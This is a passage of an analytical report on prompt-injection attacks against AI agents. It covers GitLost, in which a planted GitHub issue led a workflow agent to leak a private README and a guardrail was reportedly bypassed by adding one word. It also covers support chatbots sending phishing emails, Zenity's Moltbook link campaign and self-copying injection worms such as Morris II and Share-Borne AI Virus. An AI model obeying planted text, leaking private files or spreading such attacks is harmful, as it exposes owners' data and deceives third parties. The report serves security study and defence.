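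The planted issue looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a meeting, with a short list of open questions. One was about the README, the page that introduces a project, in the private repository. The agent looked up the answers and proposed a comment covering the whole list, and the posting job published it. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent also posted the README of a public repository and looked for one in a third, which had none. The private README held only a few words identifying a test project, but the agent could have copied anything else it had permission to read.

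The posting job could restrict four things:

| What GitHub's software can check | How the GitLost comment fared |
|---|---|
| The kind of action | The workflow allowed comments |
| The number of actions | The agent proposed one comment |
| Unwanted patterns, such as passwords, access tokens and outside links | The README contained none |
| Signs of injection, leaked keys or malicious code, as judged by an AI model | The comment went out |

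None of these checks establishes where the text came from. GitHub's engineers use "secrets" to mean credentials such as access tokens, so removing secrets does not remove an ordinary sentence from a private file. MCP Directory's *GitLost* examined the compiled workflow and found that the rule for outgoing comments accepted any content. The agent had read-only access to GitHub throughout, which prevented it from altering the private repository, but publishing the text did not require altering it.

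The AI check had the best chance of noticing the leak. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it uses the same AI engine as the workflow by default, so it may miss the same things as the first model. It also receives a description of the workflow's purpose to help it tell legitimate actions from suspicious ones. This workflow's purpose was to answer issues, so a comment answering one could look legitimate even though it contained the leak.

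Noma reports that a guardrail stopped an earlier version of the request. Adding one linking word got past it, apparently because the request then looked like the next item in an existing task. Accounts differ on which safeguard the word bypassed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the refusal to GitHub Copilot's built-in protections, while MCP Directory describes a bypass of the separate AI check. Expert Insights also names Copilot as the model, but the workflow file that MCP Directory reproduces specifies Claude Opus 4.6.

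None of these accounts includes how often the attack failed. The published issue is number 153 in the test repository, which suggests a lot of experimenting, but GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, and many of them may have been unrelated to the attack.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* quotes Levi as saying that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait. That is true where software assigns new issues automatically. Otherwise, someone in the organisation would have to assign the issue, which a plausible message from a sales executive might well prompt them to do. MCP Directory notes that Noma's researchers assigned theirs themselves.

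GitHub's engineers knew the checks left a gap. GitHub's *Security Architecture* states that the layer containing safe outputs does not protect against wrongly granted permissions. In March, four months before the disclosure, GitHub had announced that controls based on whether material is public or private would follow "in the coming months".

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a rule that would stop agents from publishing private data. Software labels agents and resources by secrecy, and an agent may write only to places whose label covers its own. An agent carrying a private repository's label could not comment on a public issue, even if the comment looked harmless.

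### The dispute over GitLost

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. According to The Next Web, Noma suggested only a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note by the time of the article, and it did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. MCP Directory found no change to the code and no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

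Several developers replied on Noma's test issue that GitHub had nothing to fix. The workflow's declared permissions let it read only its own repository. Its wider access came from a separate token, which the researchers had created for private repositories and given to an agent that answered the public. GitHub advises teams in its documentation to grant access only to the repositories they need. One critic on the forum Hacker News compared the set-up to running strangers' code on a machine that holds passwords.

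MCP Directory accepts these facts but replies that any demonstration has to create the condition it is meant to test. What matters is how many organisations have given a broad token to an agent that reads public issues. MCP Directory guesses that some have, because one token for a whole organisation is more convenient than one for each repository, but nobody in the dispute offers a count.

The critics are right that the token was used within the permissions its creators had granted. But a team could reasonably expect something called "safe outputs" to keep private files out of public comments. GitHub says its compiler, the program that turns a team's description into a runnable workflow, rejects overly permissive settings, but Noma's workflow compiled. A warning at that point would have been easy for GitHub to add, and people who never read the security documentation would have seen it.

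A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* pointed out that the remedy for SQL injection does not fit here, because the owner wants the agent to act on the input. Noma's workflow existed to answer questions in issues, and the planted question was one of them. GitLost therefore resembles the museum's digest more than Dana's inbox. Even a model that perfectly separated its owner's instructions from strangers' text might have answered, because its owner had told it to answer strangers.

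Another commenter on Hacker News, quoted by MCP Directory, proposed giving an agent no permission that the person using it lacks. An agent replying to public issues could then read only public material, so the attack would fail even if the model followed the injected instructions. However, the agent could no longer use internal documents to answer outsiders, which may be why a team gave it a broad token.

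### Support chatbots that wrote to other people

Customer-service chatbots are built to talk to strangers, and some can send email. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes attacks on such systems that Inti De Ceukelaire presented at the security conference DEF CON. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, where firms pay outsiders to report flaws. The findings earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends.

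Many chatbots offer to email a copy of the conversation, including whatever the visitor typed, from the company's support address. If the visitor can have the copy sent to someone else, that person receives the visitor's text in an email from the company. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say most security teams would consider this alone worth knowing about but not urgent.

One chatbot also continued its conversations by email and identified customers by the sender's address. The researchers forged a customer's address and emailed the chatbot a simple instruction, and it sent that customer a phishing email. The phishing email came from the company's real support address, so checking the sender would not have exposed it.

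This is similar to owner impersonation, except that the researchers posed as a customer of the company that owns the agent. Customers are entitled to request some information, such as their own billing statements, so an impostor can request it too. In some tests, the researchers received copies of replies containing the customer's confidential data. Stricter checks on the sender's address do not always help. In one technique, the customer's automatic out-of-office reply carried the attacker's instruction to the company from the customer's real mailbox.

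In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) treats this as a missing identity check rather than a prompt injection problem. Willison (2026) made a similar comment in June about Meta, which had let a support chatbot take someone through the entire account recovery process. Willison thought the resulting account takeovers hardly counted as prompt injection.

Attackers can also reach a support chatbot through a public page. Some companies use software that collects pages from their website for the chatbot to consult, and it may not distinguish official policies from comments on the customer forum. The researchers posted a forum comment mentioning a discount code that did not exist. Once the software had collected the comment, the chatbot could offer the code to customers and cite the comment as its source. As with the museum's false notice, the false promise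 appears to come from the company.

Companies have responded to such reports very differently. In another test, hidden text in an email led the assistant in Google's Chrome browser to send the attacker a copy of a reply containing a login code. Google's vulnerability programme marked the report "Won't Fix".

Microsoft did act on an earlier finding about Copilot Studio, its product for building company agents. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes how an attacker could take over a customer-service agent modelled on Microsoft's published example and extract the company's customer records. The researchers had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the open internet. They received $8,000 and list the problem as fixed, but by this they mean only that the injection they used no longer works. Other wordings may still succeed, as they did against Comet.

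### Who could attack, and who would have noticed

None of these attacks required access to the owner's account or machine. They differ in what the owner had asked the agent to do and in whether anyone had a chance to stop the message.

| Case | Who could plant the text | What the owner had asked for | Who could see the result | Would a confirmation have appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Anyone with a Reddit account | A summary of a page | Anyone reading the thread | No |
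| GitHub connector | Anyone with a GitHub account | A look at open issues | Anyone | Yes, unless the user had chosen "Always Allow" |
| Comment and Control | Outside contributors | Review of contributions, or work on an issue | Anyone able to read the project's GitHub pages | No, though a developer first assigned the issue to Copilot |
| GitLost | Anyone with a GitHub account | A reply to each assigned issue | Anyone | No |
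| Support chatbot's phishing email | Anyone able to email the company | Help for customers | The customer who received it | No |

The users of Comet and the GitHub connector had only asked their agents to read something. As in Dana's case, a request to confirm a post would have looked out of place, and software could have blocked posting during the task.

GitLost and the chatbot are closer to the museum's case, because sending messages was part of the agents' job. A reviewer could have rejected the message only by knowing that one of the files was private, or by reading the email closely enough to recognise the fraud.

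The public posts exposed data to everyone, but the owner could find them too. GitHub's product keeps detailed logs, which would help a team reconstruct a leak after discovering it. A phishing email goes to one person, and the company may learn of it only if that person complains or someone reads the outgoing mail.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

All these cases are demonstrations by researchers. Brave competes with Perplexity, Invariant and Noma sell defences against the attacks they describe, and Intigriti's business depends on companies paying people to find flaws. These interests are a reason to be cautious about words like "critical", but less of a reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Noma left its test issue and workflow open to the public, so its critics could find the token and argue about it. The chatbot findings are harder to check because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not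 name most of the companies, although the bounties suggest those companies took the reports seriously.

There is little sign so far that criminals have used these attacks. OffSeq's entry on the April disclosure listed no known exploitation of Comment and Control. In September 2026, Cross's *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* reported no confirmed exploitation of GitLost. The same month, Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* reported that a speaker at the Black Hat security conference expected a wave of attacks on agents. Axios noted that many of the incidents then in the news involved agents acting in ways their makers had not intended, rather than attackers breaking into organisations through them.

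The lack of reports is weaker evidence against attacks through the chatbots than against attacks through GitHub. Someone who receives a phishing email from a company's real support address has little reason to suspect the chatbot, and the company may never see the email. On GitHub, the stolen text would stay in a public comment or pull request until someone deleted it, so other users would have a fair chance of noticing a large campaign. They could easily miss a single theft from a little-read project.

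## Posts on Moltbook that agents acted on

Most of the attacks on browsers and coding agents targeted accounts the researchers had set up themselves, but a field experiment on Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, reached strangers' agents. The researchers tried only to get agents to visit a harmless web page, which received visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in under a week.

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic-based communities called "submolts". People may read it, but only agents are supposed to write. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash, the laboratory agent that tried and failed to post its false accusation on Moltbook.

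### A forum that agents check on a timer

An owner connects an OpenClaw agent to Moltbook by giving it a "skill", a text file with instructions for fetching posts, commenting, voting and publishing. The skill also includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat file, a list of recurring tasks that the model reads whenever OpenClaw activates it, so the agent keeps visiting the forum without being asked.

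An excerpt published by Willison shows that at launch the skill set an interval of at least four hours between check-ins. The default had dropped to 30 minutes by the time Zenity Labs wrote *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, an undated account of the field experiment. At each check-in, the agent downloads a page of instructions from Moltbook's website and follows it. The page tells the agent to fetch the newest posts and suggests that it publish a post when it has something to share.

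The agent therefore reads strangers' posts into its context window on a schedule, in a session where it can also post publicly. ClawHub's *Molt Skills*, an entry in a library of OpenClaw add-ons, includes an automated security scan of one copy of the skill, with a warning that the agent could take public actions "without the user reviewing each action".

Whoever controls Moltbook's instruction page could also redirect every agent that follows it, much as Negev could change Ash's rules by editing a linked document. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, exposing about 1.5 million agent keys. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Moltbook has since fixed the problem.

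### Testing posts on a copied feed

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, wanted to know how many agents on Moltbook were active and whether a post could get them to act. Its researchers put a link in their posts and counted visits to the linked page, which only logged each visitor's address.

Zenity's researchers first had to get agents to see their posts. Moltbook's "Hot" list hardly changed, and some posts had stayed near the top for more than 17 days. On the list of newest posts, cryptocurrency spam pushed everything else down within minutes. The researchers' first handwritten post got five upvotes, several comments and a few visits. When they reposted it, Moltbook suspended the account. A reworded version got no upvotes or comments, and they could not tell whether the wording or the timing was the reason.

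In the laboratory, the researchers avoided the timing problem by saving copies of Moltbook's newest-posts feed on their own server, replacing one post with test text, and having their own agents check in there instead of on the real site. The agents ran on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus, which seemed popular among OpenClaw users. For each version of the post, the researchers recorded whether an agent ignored it, upvoted it, commented or followed the link.

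The agents mostly ignored posts written like simple injections. They skipped or downvoted posts that pushed for engagement, and posts in languages other than English did much worse. Stories worked better, such as a first-person account of an investigation that ended with an open question. Posts about agents' own settings, check-ins and skills also worked better, and Zenity suggests this was because the agents' context already contained the same terms.

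Ye and colleagues' argument about familiar attacks would explain this, since a story with a link does not look like an attack and readers ordinarily open links. Zenity gives no success rates for its laboratory tests, so the tests do not show how much better the stories worked or whether one model was more cautious than another.

### A thousand addresses in 70 countries

For the live campaign, Zenity chose one theme, a plan for a network through which agents could coordinate. It used software to write many versions in different voices so that Moltbook's duplicate filter would not catch them. Moltbook limited each account to one post every two hours on its first day and one every 30 minutes after that, so the researchers ran several accounts at once, which also upvoted one another. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity, and 19 comments from other accounts.

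In under a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 addresses, Germany for 72 and the United Kingdom for 33.

Zenity counts each address as an agent in its headline, although it refers to "hundreds" of active agents in its conclusion. One agent can appear twice if its home connection changes address during the week, while several agents on a company network may share one address. People and search engine crawlers can also read Moltbook and follow links. Zenity states that it recorded only agents but does not explain how it told them apart from other visitors.

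It is also not known how many agents read the posts and did nothing, so the campaign's attack success rate can't be calculated. The campaign shows that a stranger with a handful of accounts could get agents in many countries to act, but not whether most of the agents that read the posts complied or very few did.

Following a link is also a much smaller step than sending a harmful message. Agents routinely fetch web pages, and an owner who allows browsing may not object to one more visit. Zenity argues that a malicious poster could have used the same method to give far worse instructions. Its laboratory results give reason to doubt this, because the agents ignored posts that looked like attacks, and a request to email private files would look more like an attack than a link does. An attacker might get around this by putting the harmful instructions on the linked page, which the agent would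 read next, but Zenity did not test that.

The 19 comments are more relevant to unauthorised publication, because each was published in response to a stranger's post. They were harmless, and owners who had connected their agents to a forum presumably expected comments. Zenity also found other accounts publishing variations of its posts, and it links to three examples. Self-copying messages could explain these, but so could owners who liked the idea and told their agents to write about it.

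People may also have directed some of the visits. Zenity points out that an OpenClaw agent will immediately post the exact words its owner gives it. An owner could also tell the agent to open a link. The experiment measured only outgoing traffic from an agent's connection, so it could not identify who had prompted the agent.

The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports a study in which agents that commented on a post did not move closer to its content in their later writing, which the researchers call "interaction without influence". This does not contradict Zenity's finding, because an attacker does not need to change an agent's outlook. A single visit or email during one check-in is enough, even if the agent goes back to its usual subjects afterwards.

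### Counting attacks in the public posts

Whereas Zenity studied its own posts, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) looked for attacks across all of Moltbook. It covered the site's first nine days, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 27,269 agents. Software searched the text for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915 instances, about 4% of all content.

By one count, 61.5% of the attacks were "API injection", 31.9% were social engineering and 3.7% were traditional prompt injection. The social engineering attacks used persuasion, such as philosophical essays urging agents to free themselves from human rules. Of the replies to attack posts, 4.9% complied, 7.5% were defensive and 17.0% discussed the post as an interesting idea. Most of the rest were neutral.

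Zhang and colleagues' numbers do not establish their conclusion that social attacks are the most effective, although it would match Zenity's success with stories. The 31.9% is social engineering's share of the attacks that people or agents posted, and does not measure how many worked. A "compliant" reply also doesn't show what an agent did, since an agent can write that it agrees and do nothing, or follow an instruction without replying. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword methods may overcount or undercount attacks.

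The attacks also rely on engagement, since attack posts scored 309.3 on average, compared with 51.3 for normal posts. The four highest-scoring posts were all social engineering, with a combined score of about 2.77 million. Even if each of the 15,915 attacks had been a separate post, those four would account for more than half of the average score for attack posts.

Large scores on Moltbook are poor evidence that many agents found a post persuasive. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the data. Another post in the same collection described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included working code to exploit it.

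*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined a larger set of 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model sorted the posts, and people checked a sample of about 400. The study classed 18.28% of the posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were classed as "manipulative", which included flattery, appeals to fear and hostility towards humans. Reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this category.

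The malicious category is smaller, at 3,378 posts (1.48% of the total), and more reliable, because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the flagged posts. Some asked agents for their API keys or tried to make them run commands on their owners' machines. Others offered free access to a good model through a stranger's server, which could then read everything the agent sent. Many harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions of trading, automation and agent tools, so an agent could come across one without visiting a disreputable part of the site.

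A few people can produce a great deal of this material. Two accounts, probably run by one operator, published 7,179 harmful or deceptive posts on 31 January, nearly 5,000 of them in one minute. Their total equals about 17% of all the harmful posts in the study. One of their two campaigns imitated hidden system tags to collect upvotes and follows.

10a Labs measured what agents could read and did not examine whether any of them acted on it. Zenity measured an action but not how many agents had the chance to take it. Nobody has yet followed a known group of agents on Moltbook from a planted post to what each agent did next.

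### Who started the famous stories

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discover consciousness, start a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and turn against humanity. Li (2026) analysed 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments by 22,020 agents, and argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of this.

Li argues that an agent acting only at its timed check-ins should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each account with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A score below 0.5 counts as regular, suggesting an agent working alone, and a score above 1 counts as irregular, suggesting a person's involvement. Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts, 26.5% were regular, 36.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between.

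Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had spread widely:

| Theme | Posting pattern of the first account |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed |
| Affectionate talk of "my human" | Too few posts to classify |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify |

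None of the six began with a clearly regular account. Moltbook's own skill file used the phrase "my human" when suggesting topics, which is a simpler explanation for the phrase than a person's prompt or an agent's initiative.

The timing score is weaker evidence of human prompting than Li suggests. Agents check in on a timer but post only when they have something to add. An agent that checks in every four hours and posts, at random, one time in four would score about 0.87, in the mixed range, with nobody prompting it. The first account to post messages hostile to humans scored 0.88.

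Moltbook also went offline, for 44 hours according to Li. An agent that had posted every four hours ten times and then resumed after that break would score about 1.5 and look irregular, unless Li excluded the break from the calculation. The opposite error is also possible, because a script that posts fixed text on a schedule looks regular. One group of posts that Li describes as mostly autonomous was about minting a cryptocurrency token, which owners had set their agents to do.

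Li acknowledges having no set of accounts known to be run by people on which to check the method, but other evidence of human involvement does not depend on it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Zhang and colleagues found that agents were busiest during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that their owners were involved.

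In Li's strongest case, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all the comments collected, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four. Three of them, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, also wrote three of the four top-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. The posts that seemed to show agents winning over other agents may therefore have come largely from one person.

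### What this does to claims about false information

A story's popularity does not show that agents believed it or passed it on if one person started it and repeated it through their own accounts. Li found that 91% of the material on the six themes was in new posts or other top-level text rather than replies. Zhang and colleagues found that only 0.09% of comments were two or more levels deep in a conversation. Both patterns look more like broadcasting than a rumour spreading from agent to agent.

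Li also estimates, from features such as length, that human influence halves with every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies. Posts shrank from 108 words at the top to 19 two levels down in threads that people had apparently started, and from 113 to 22 in threads apparently started by independent agents. Because the two rates are so similar, the drop in length reflects replies being short rather than human influence fading, and even a 19-word reply can repeat a false claim from the original post.

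Moltbook therefore provides little evidence that agents invent falsehoods and spread them to each other. The best-documented false belief from Moltbook spread among people, who mistook staged posts for signs of machine consciousness.

10a Labs argues that an attack has the same consequences whether a person or an agent delivers it, and this is right about the risk to an agent that reads planted text. Zenity's posts came from people using agents' accounts, as most injections do, and still drew visits. Li's evidence weakens Zenity's result only to the extent that people were also directing the agents that read the posts.

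### Moltbook since February

Moltbook was busiest soon after its launch. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from the launch to 29 March. Daily comments peaked at 4.4 million on 5 February, and daily posts peaked at 371,221 on 9 February before settling in the low tens of thousands. The comments Ayan counted for 5 February alone are more than ten times what either Li or Zhang and colleagues gathered over their whole study periods, so their percentages describe a small part of the traffic.

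Over the two months, 62.8% of posts were short strings of code that claimed or moved cryptocurrency tokens. On the busiest day, they made up 96% of posts. By March, there were roughly as many ordinary posts each day as token posts. Ayan could not determine which agents ran on their own, because Moltbook did not verify this. In February the site added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can use a script to send the puzzle to a language model.

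Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta did not disclose the price. It said the deal would open up new ways for agents to work for people and businesses.

The forum is still running. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), in a version revised in October, analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Ayan had already counted 175,036 by the end of March. The counting methods may differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that most of the later posts came from agents that had joined in the first two months. In June the site listed almost 2.9 million registered agents, far more than a planted post could reach.

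## Messages that copy themselves from agent to agent

It is unclear whether self-copying messages explain the variants of Zenity's posts that appeared on Moltbook. In laboratory experiments, researchers can follow a planted message from one assistant to the next and count the copies. Several such messages have passed through long chains of assistants, but only in tests.

A self-copying message can lie unused for weeks before an agent includes it in something it writes. Many email assistants keep a searchable store of their owner's messages. When the owner asks for a draft, the software finds the stored messages that most resemble the task and adds them to the context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

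Suppose Dana's assistant works this way, and a supplier's email about floor tiles contains a self-copying message. At first, the assistant only stores the email. A week later, Dana asks for a draft to a client about tiles. The software retrieves the supplier's email, the model follows the planted text, and the draft includes a copy of it. Dana sends the draft without reading to the end. The client's assistant stores the email and may copy the text again when the client next writes to someone about tiles.

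The chain breaks if the software never retrieves the email, if the model ignores the planted text or garbles it, or if Dana deletes the odd paragraph. Unlike a conventional computer worm, which copies its own code exactly, a self-copying message depends on a language model to reproduce it, so parts can go missing. But it needs no stolen passwords, because each assistant writes in its owner's name to people the owner already deals with.

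### Morris II and the Enron mailboxes

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested this route through stored email. They named their attack Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Their figures come from the paper's second version, dated January 2025.

The researchers attacked an email program they had written from published sample code, rather than a commercial product, and connected to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They filled it with real messages from Enron, the American energy company whose staff email became public after its collapse. They picked 20 employees at random and took 50 sent and 50 received emails for each, 2,000 in all, then added the planted email to every mailbox.

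The program then drafted 3,000 messages, split equally among new emails written from a subject line, expansions of a short text, and replies. The attack counted as successful if the software retrieved the planted email and the model both copied it and leaked private data. When the model was given 20 stored emails at a time, this happened in about 20% of the replies and expansions. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new mailbox about once in every five emails. The attack succeeded less often in emails written from a subject line, because the planted email opened with a paragraph about Enron and the subject lines did not mention the company.

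That rate depends heavily on the mailboxes being small. Each search covered 100 emails, so 20 chosen at random would have included the planted one 20% of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000, a random choice of 20 would include it 0.2% of the time. An attacker can try to improve the odds by writing about the victim's usual subjects. In another of the paper's tests, the software retrieved 70% of each mailbox, so a random choice would have included the planted email 70% of the time. The software retrieved it 77.1% of the time when it opened with the Enron paragraph and 19.5% of the time when it opened with general greetings. Compared with a random choice, the Enron opening raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points, and the greetings lowered it by 50.5.

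A separate test measured how well the text survived repeated copying. The researchers passed it through the mailboxes of all 20 employees, one after another, in 50 random orders. They supplied the planted email at every step rather than relying on the search to find it, so the results exclude retrieval failures. Up to the 11th hop, or transfer from one assistant to the next, copying and data theft succeeded together more than 90% of the time. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model received.

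The rate also depended on the model. It stayed near 100% for all 20 hops with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. This gap may reflect differences in copying accuracy as much as in resistance to attack, because the researchers counted only exact copies, and a slightly altered copy might still have worked.

Morris II could not choose a recipient or send anything itself. A person asked for each draft and could have noticed the extra text. Attackers can hide instructions in characters that do not display, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the leaked data would remain visible. That data went to whoever received the email, not to the attacker, so the leak could embarrass victims but did not give the attacker anything to steal from them with. Some of the data was also wrong. When the researchers used the worm to collect email addresses, 26% of those listed did not appear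 in the ten emails given to the model, and with 100 emails this rose to 37%. The model had often guessed an address from a person's name.

The researchers also built a detector that compares each draft with the emails the model had just read and warns the user if the draft overlaps too much with them. It caught every copy in the main test and raised a false alarm on about one email in 66. It did less well on a different collection, Hillary Clinton's published emails, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked. A later version of the paper, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, renames the attack RAGworm and adds propaganda and product promotion to its aims.

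### Other ways to carry the text

Planted instructions can also spread without email. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's 2024 paper *Prompt Infection* showed that one could pass directly between models that exchange messages within one system. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration attack that moved between coding assistants through git repositories, which stored the attack and delivered it to the next assistant.

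Other work from 2026 used the features of always-on agents. AgentWorm spread through group messages and changed agents' configuration files, so it outlasted a single conversation. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), by Zha and Wang, studied text that sits in an agent's files and returns to the context window when a scheduled task reads them. The heartbeat file brings OpenClaw agents back to Moltbook in a similar way. The paper also followed messages between platforms and examined how their meaning degraded on the way. Zha and Wang tested in controlled environments and reported the weaknesses to the software's maintainers.

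In a 2026 study of poisoned skill files for coding agents, Wu and colleagues also tried to spread their attack through social media posts, but it never passed from the first agent to a second. This is a reason to doubt that a self-copying message produced the republished Moltbook posts, though it does not show that posts cannot carry one.

OpenAI has found self-copying messages that work on its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses before release. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, OpenAI discovered the messages in June while using this attacker to train GPT-5.6, and disclosed them in September.

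In the simplest example, a user asked an AI assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. Hidden text in the email got the AI to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole email, including the hidden text, on the pretext that the scheduling software needed it. In a second example, a dataset for a spreadsheet contained a fake system warning, which led the model to delete its report and copy the attack into a file. In a third, an agent followed a series of Slack messages that each seemed relevant to its task, and ended up sending a message to a recipient the attacker had chosen and forwarding the instructions.

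The first two attacks worked on a model based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that none of them had any effect outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI had also required the attacker to get the model to repeat the injection somewhere others could read it. The examples therefore show that these models could be made to copy an attack, but not that attacks start copying themselves when copying isn't a set goal.

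The trainer example also shows that a copy does not always infect a new assistant, since the reply went back to the one that had sent the hidden text. The two assistants could pass the text back and forth indefinitely, but it would reach a third only if someone added a recipient or used the text in another message.

OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals its automated attacker pursues during training and expects future models to resist it better. Cross reports that outside commentators want companies to limit which agents can write and send, rather than rely on training alone.

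### A poisoned file among colleagues

The most detailed measurements come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studied assistants that could not contact one another. Each assistant had one user and a private memory, and the users exchanged documents as colleagues or friends might. An assistant reads a poisoned report and saves part of the planted text in its memory. When its user later asks for an unrelated document, the assistant includes the attack in it. A colleague's assistant reads the new document and does the same.

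Models tend to shorten or reword text when they save it, so an attack copied from memory gets worse each time it passes to another agent. The researchers avoided this by running a web service. The planted text told each assistant to send every new file to the service, which inserted a clean copy of the attack and returned the file. The assistant then had to remember only the attacker's goal and the instructions to keep that goal in memory and use the service.

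The assistants ran on OpenClaw with its default memory file, but the users, their documents and their tasks were synthetic. The 36 test scenarios were set in workplaces and private life, with 3 to 12 assistants in each. One assistant received one poisoned file, and every assistant in a run used the same model. The attacker's goals ranged from planting a false preference, such as a liking for Coca-Cola, to making assistants repeatedly run software the attacker had chosen.

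| Model | Assistants that kept the attacker's goal | Assistants that also kept the means of spreading it | Runs that reached a second hop | Runs that reached a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% |

The first hop in a chain is from the poisoned file to an assistant, and the second is from that assistant to another. Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 85% of the DeepSeek chains and 73% of the GPT-OSS chains would still have been active at the seventh hop. Chains among GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi assistants usually died out well before the simulation ended. The surviving share halved about every two hops for Luna and every four for Kimi.

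Luna resisted best, but an uninfected Luna assistant that opened an infected file still adopted the goal 69% of the time, compared with 76% for Kimi, 94% for GPT-OSS and 100% for DeepSeek. The scarcity of infected files limited the attack more than assistants' rejection of what they read did. Infected assistants often left the attack out of what they wrote, so only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants opened carried it, depending on the model.

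These results come from an attack that the researchers already knew could work. They tuned the wording separately for each model, using an AI agent to propose and test revisions, and stopped only when a version had spread from one assistant to another in their development scenarios. This took 4,002 test jobs for Luna. They also tried xAI's Grok 4.6 but gave up after 571 jobs because of the cost, with about 20% of runs reaching a second hop. Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* infers that stronger models make such attacks more expensive to develop rather than impossible. Only Luna supports this inference, because the search on Grok ended too early to show whether the attack could be made to work.

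In three larger scenarios with 30 assistants each, the attack reached 60% to 80% of Luna assistants, 77% to 97% of Kimi assistants and at least 90% of the others. These runs started with three poisoned files, although the paper's conclusion attributes reach on this scale to a single one. In the smaller scenarios, with one poisoned file, average reach ranged from 38% to 98%, as shown in the table.

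Besides passing the text on, between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent files to the attacker's service, so every hop could disclose another user's documents. Morris II could not steal files this way. Defenders can cut off access to the service by preventing assistants from connecting to unknown servers. The researchers argue that the assistants do the copying and the service only tidies the result. That may be true, but their main experiments always included the service, and they acknowledge that copies degrade without it.

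Clearing an infected assistant's memory does not end the outbreak, because the assistant can be infected again by opening a file that contains the attack. In one DeepSeek run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 of the simulation's time steps. It infected 14 assistants directly, and the infections that spread from them brought its total to 22 of the run's 30.

### When a claim outlives its instructions

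A planted instruction stops spreading once a model garbles it beyond use. A false claim is harder to stop, because it can survive rewording and both people and agents can repeat it. A recipient who believed Ash's emailed accusation might have warned a colleague in different words, which would have spread the claim without any agent obeying an instruction.

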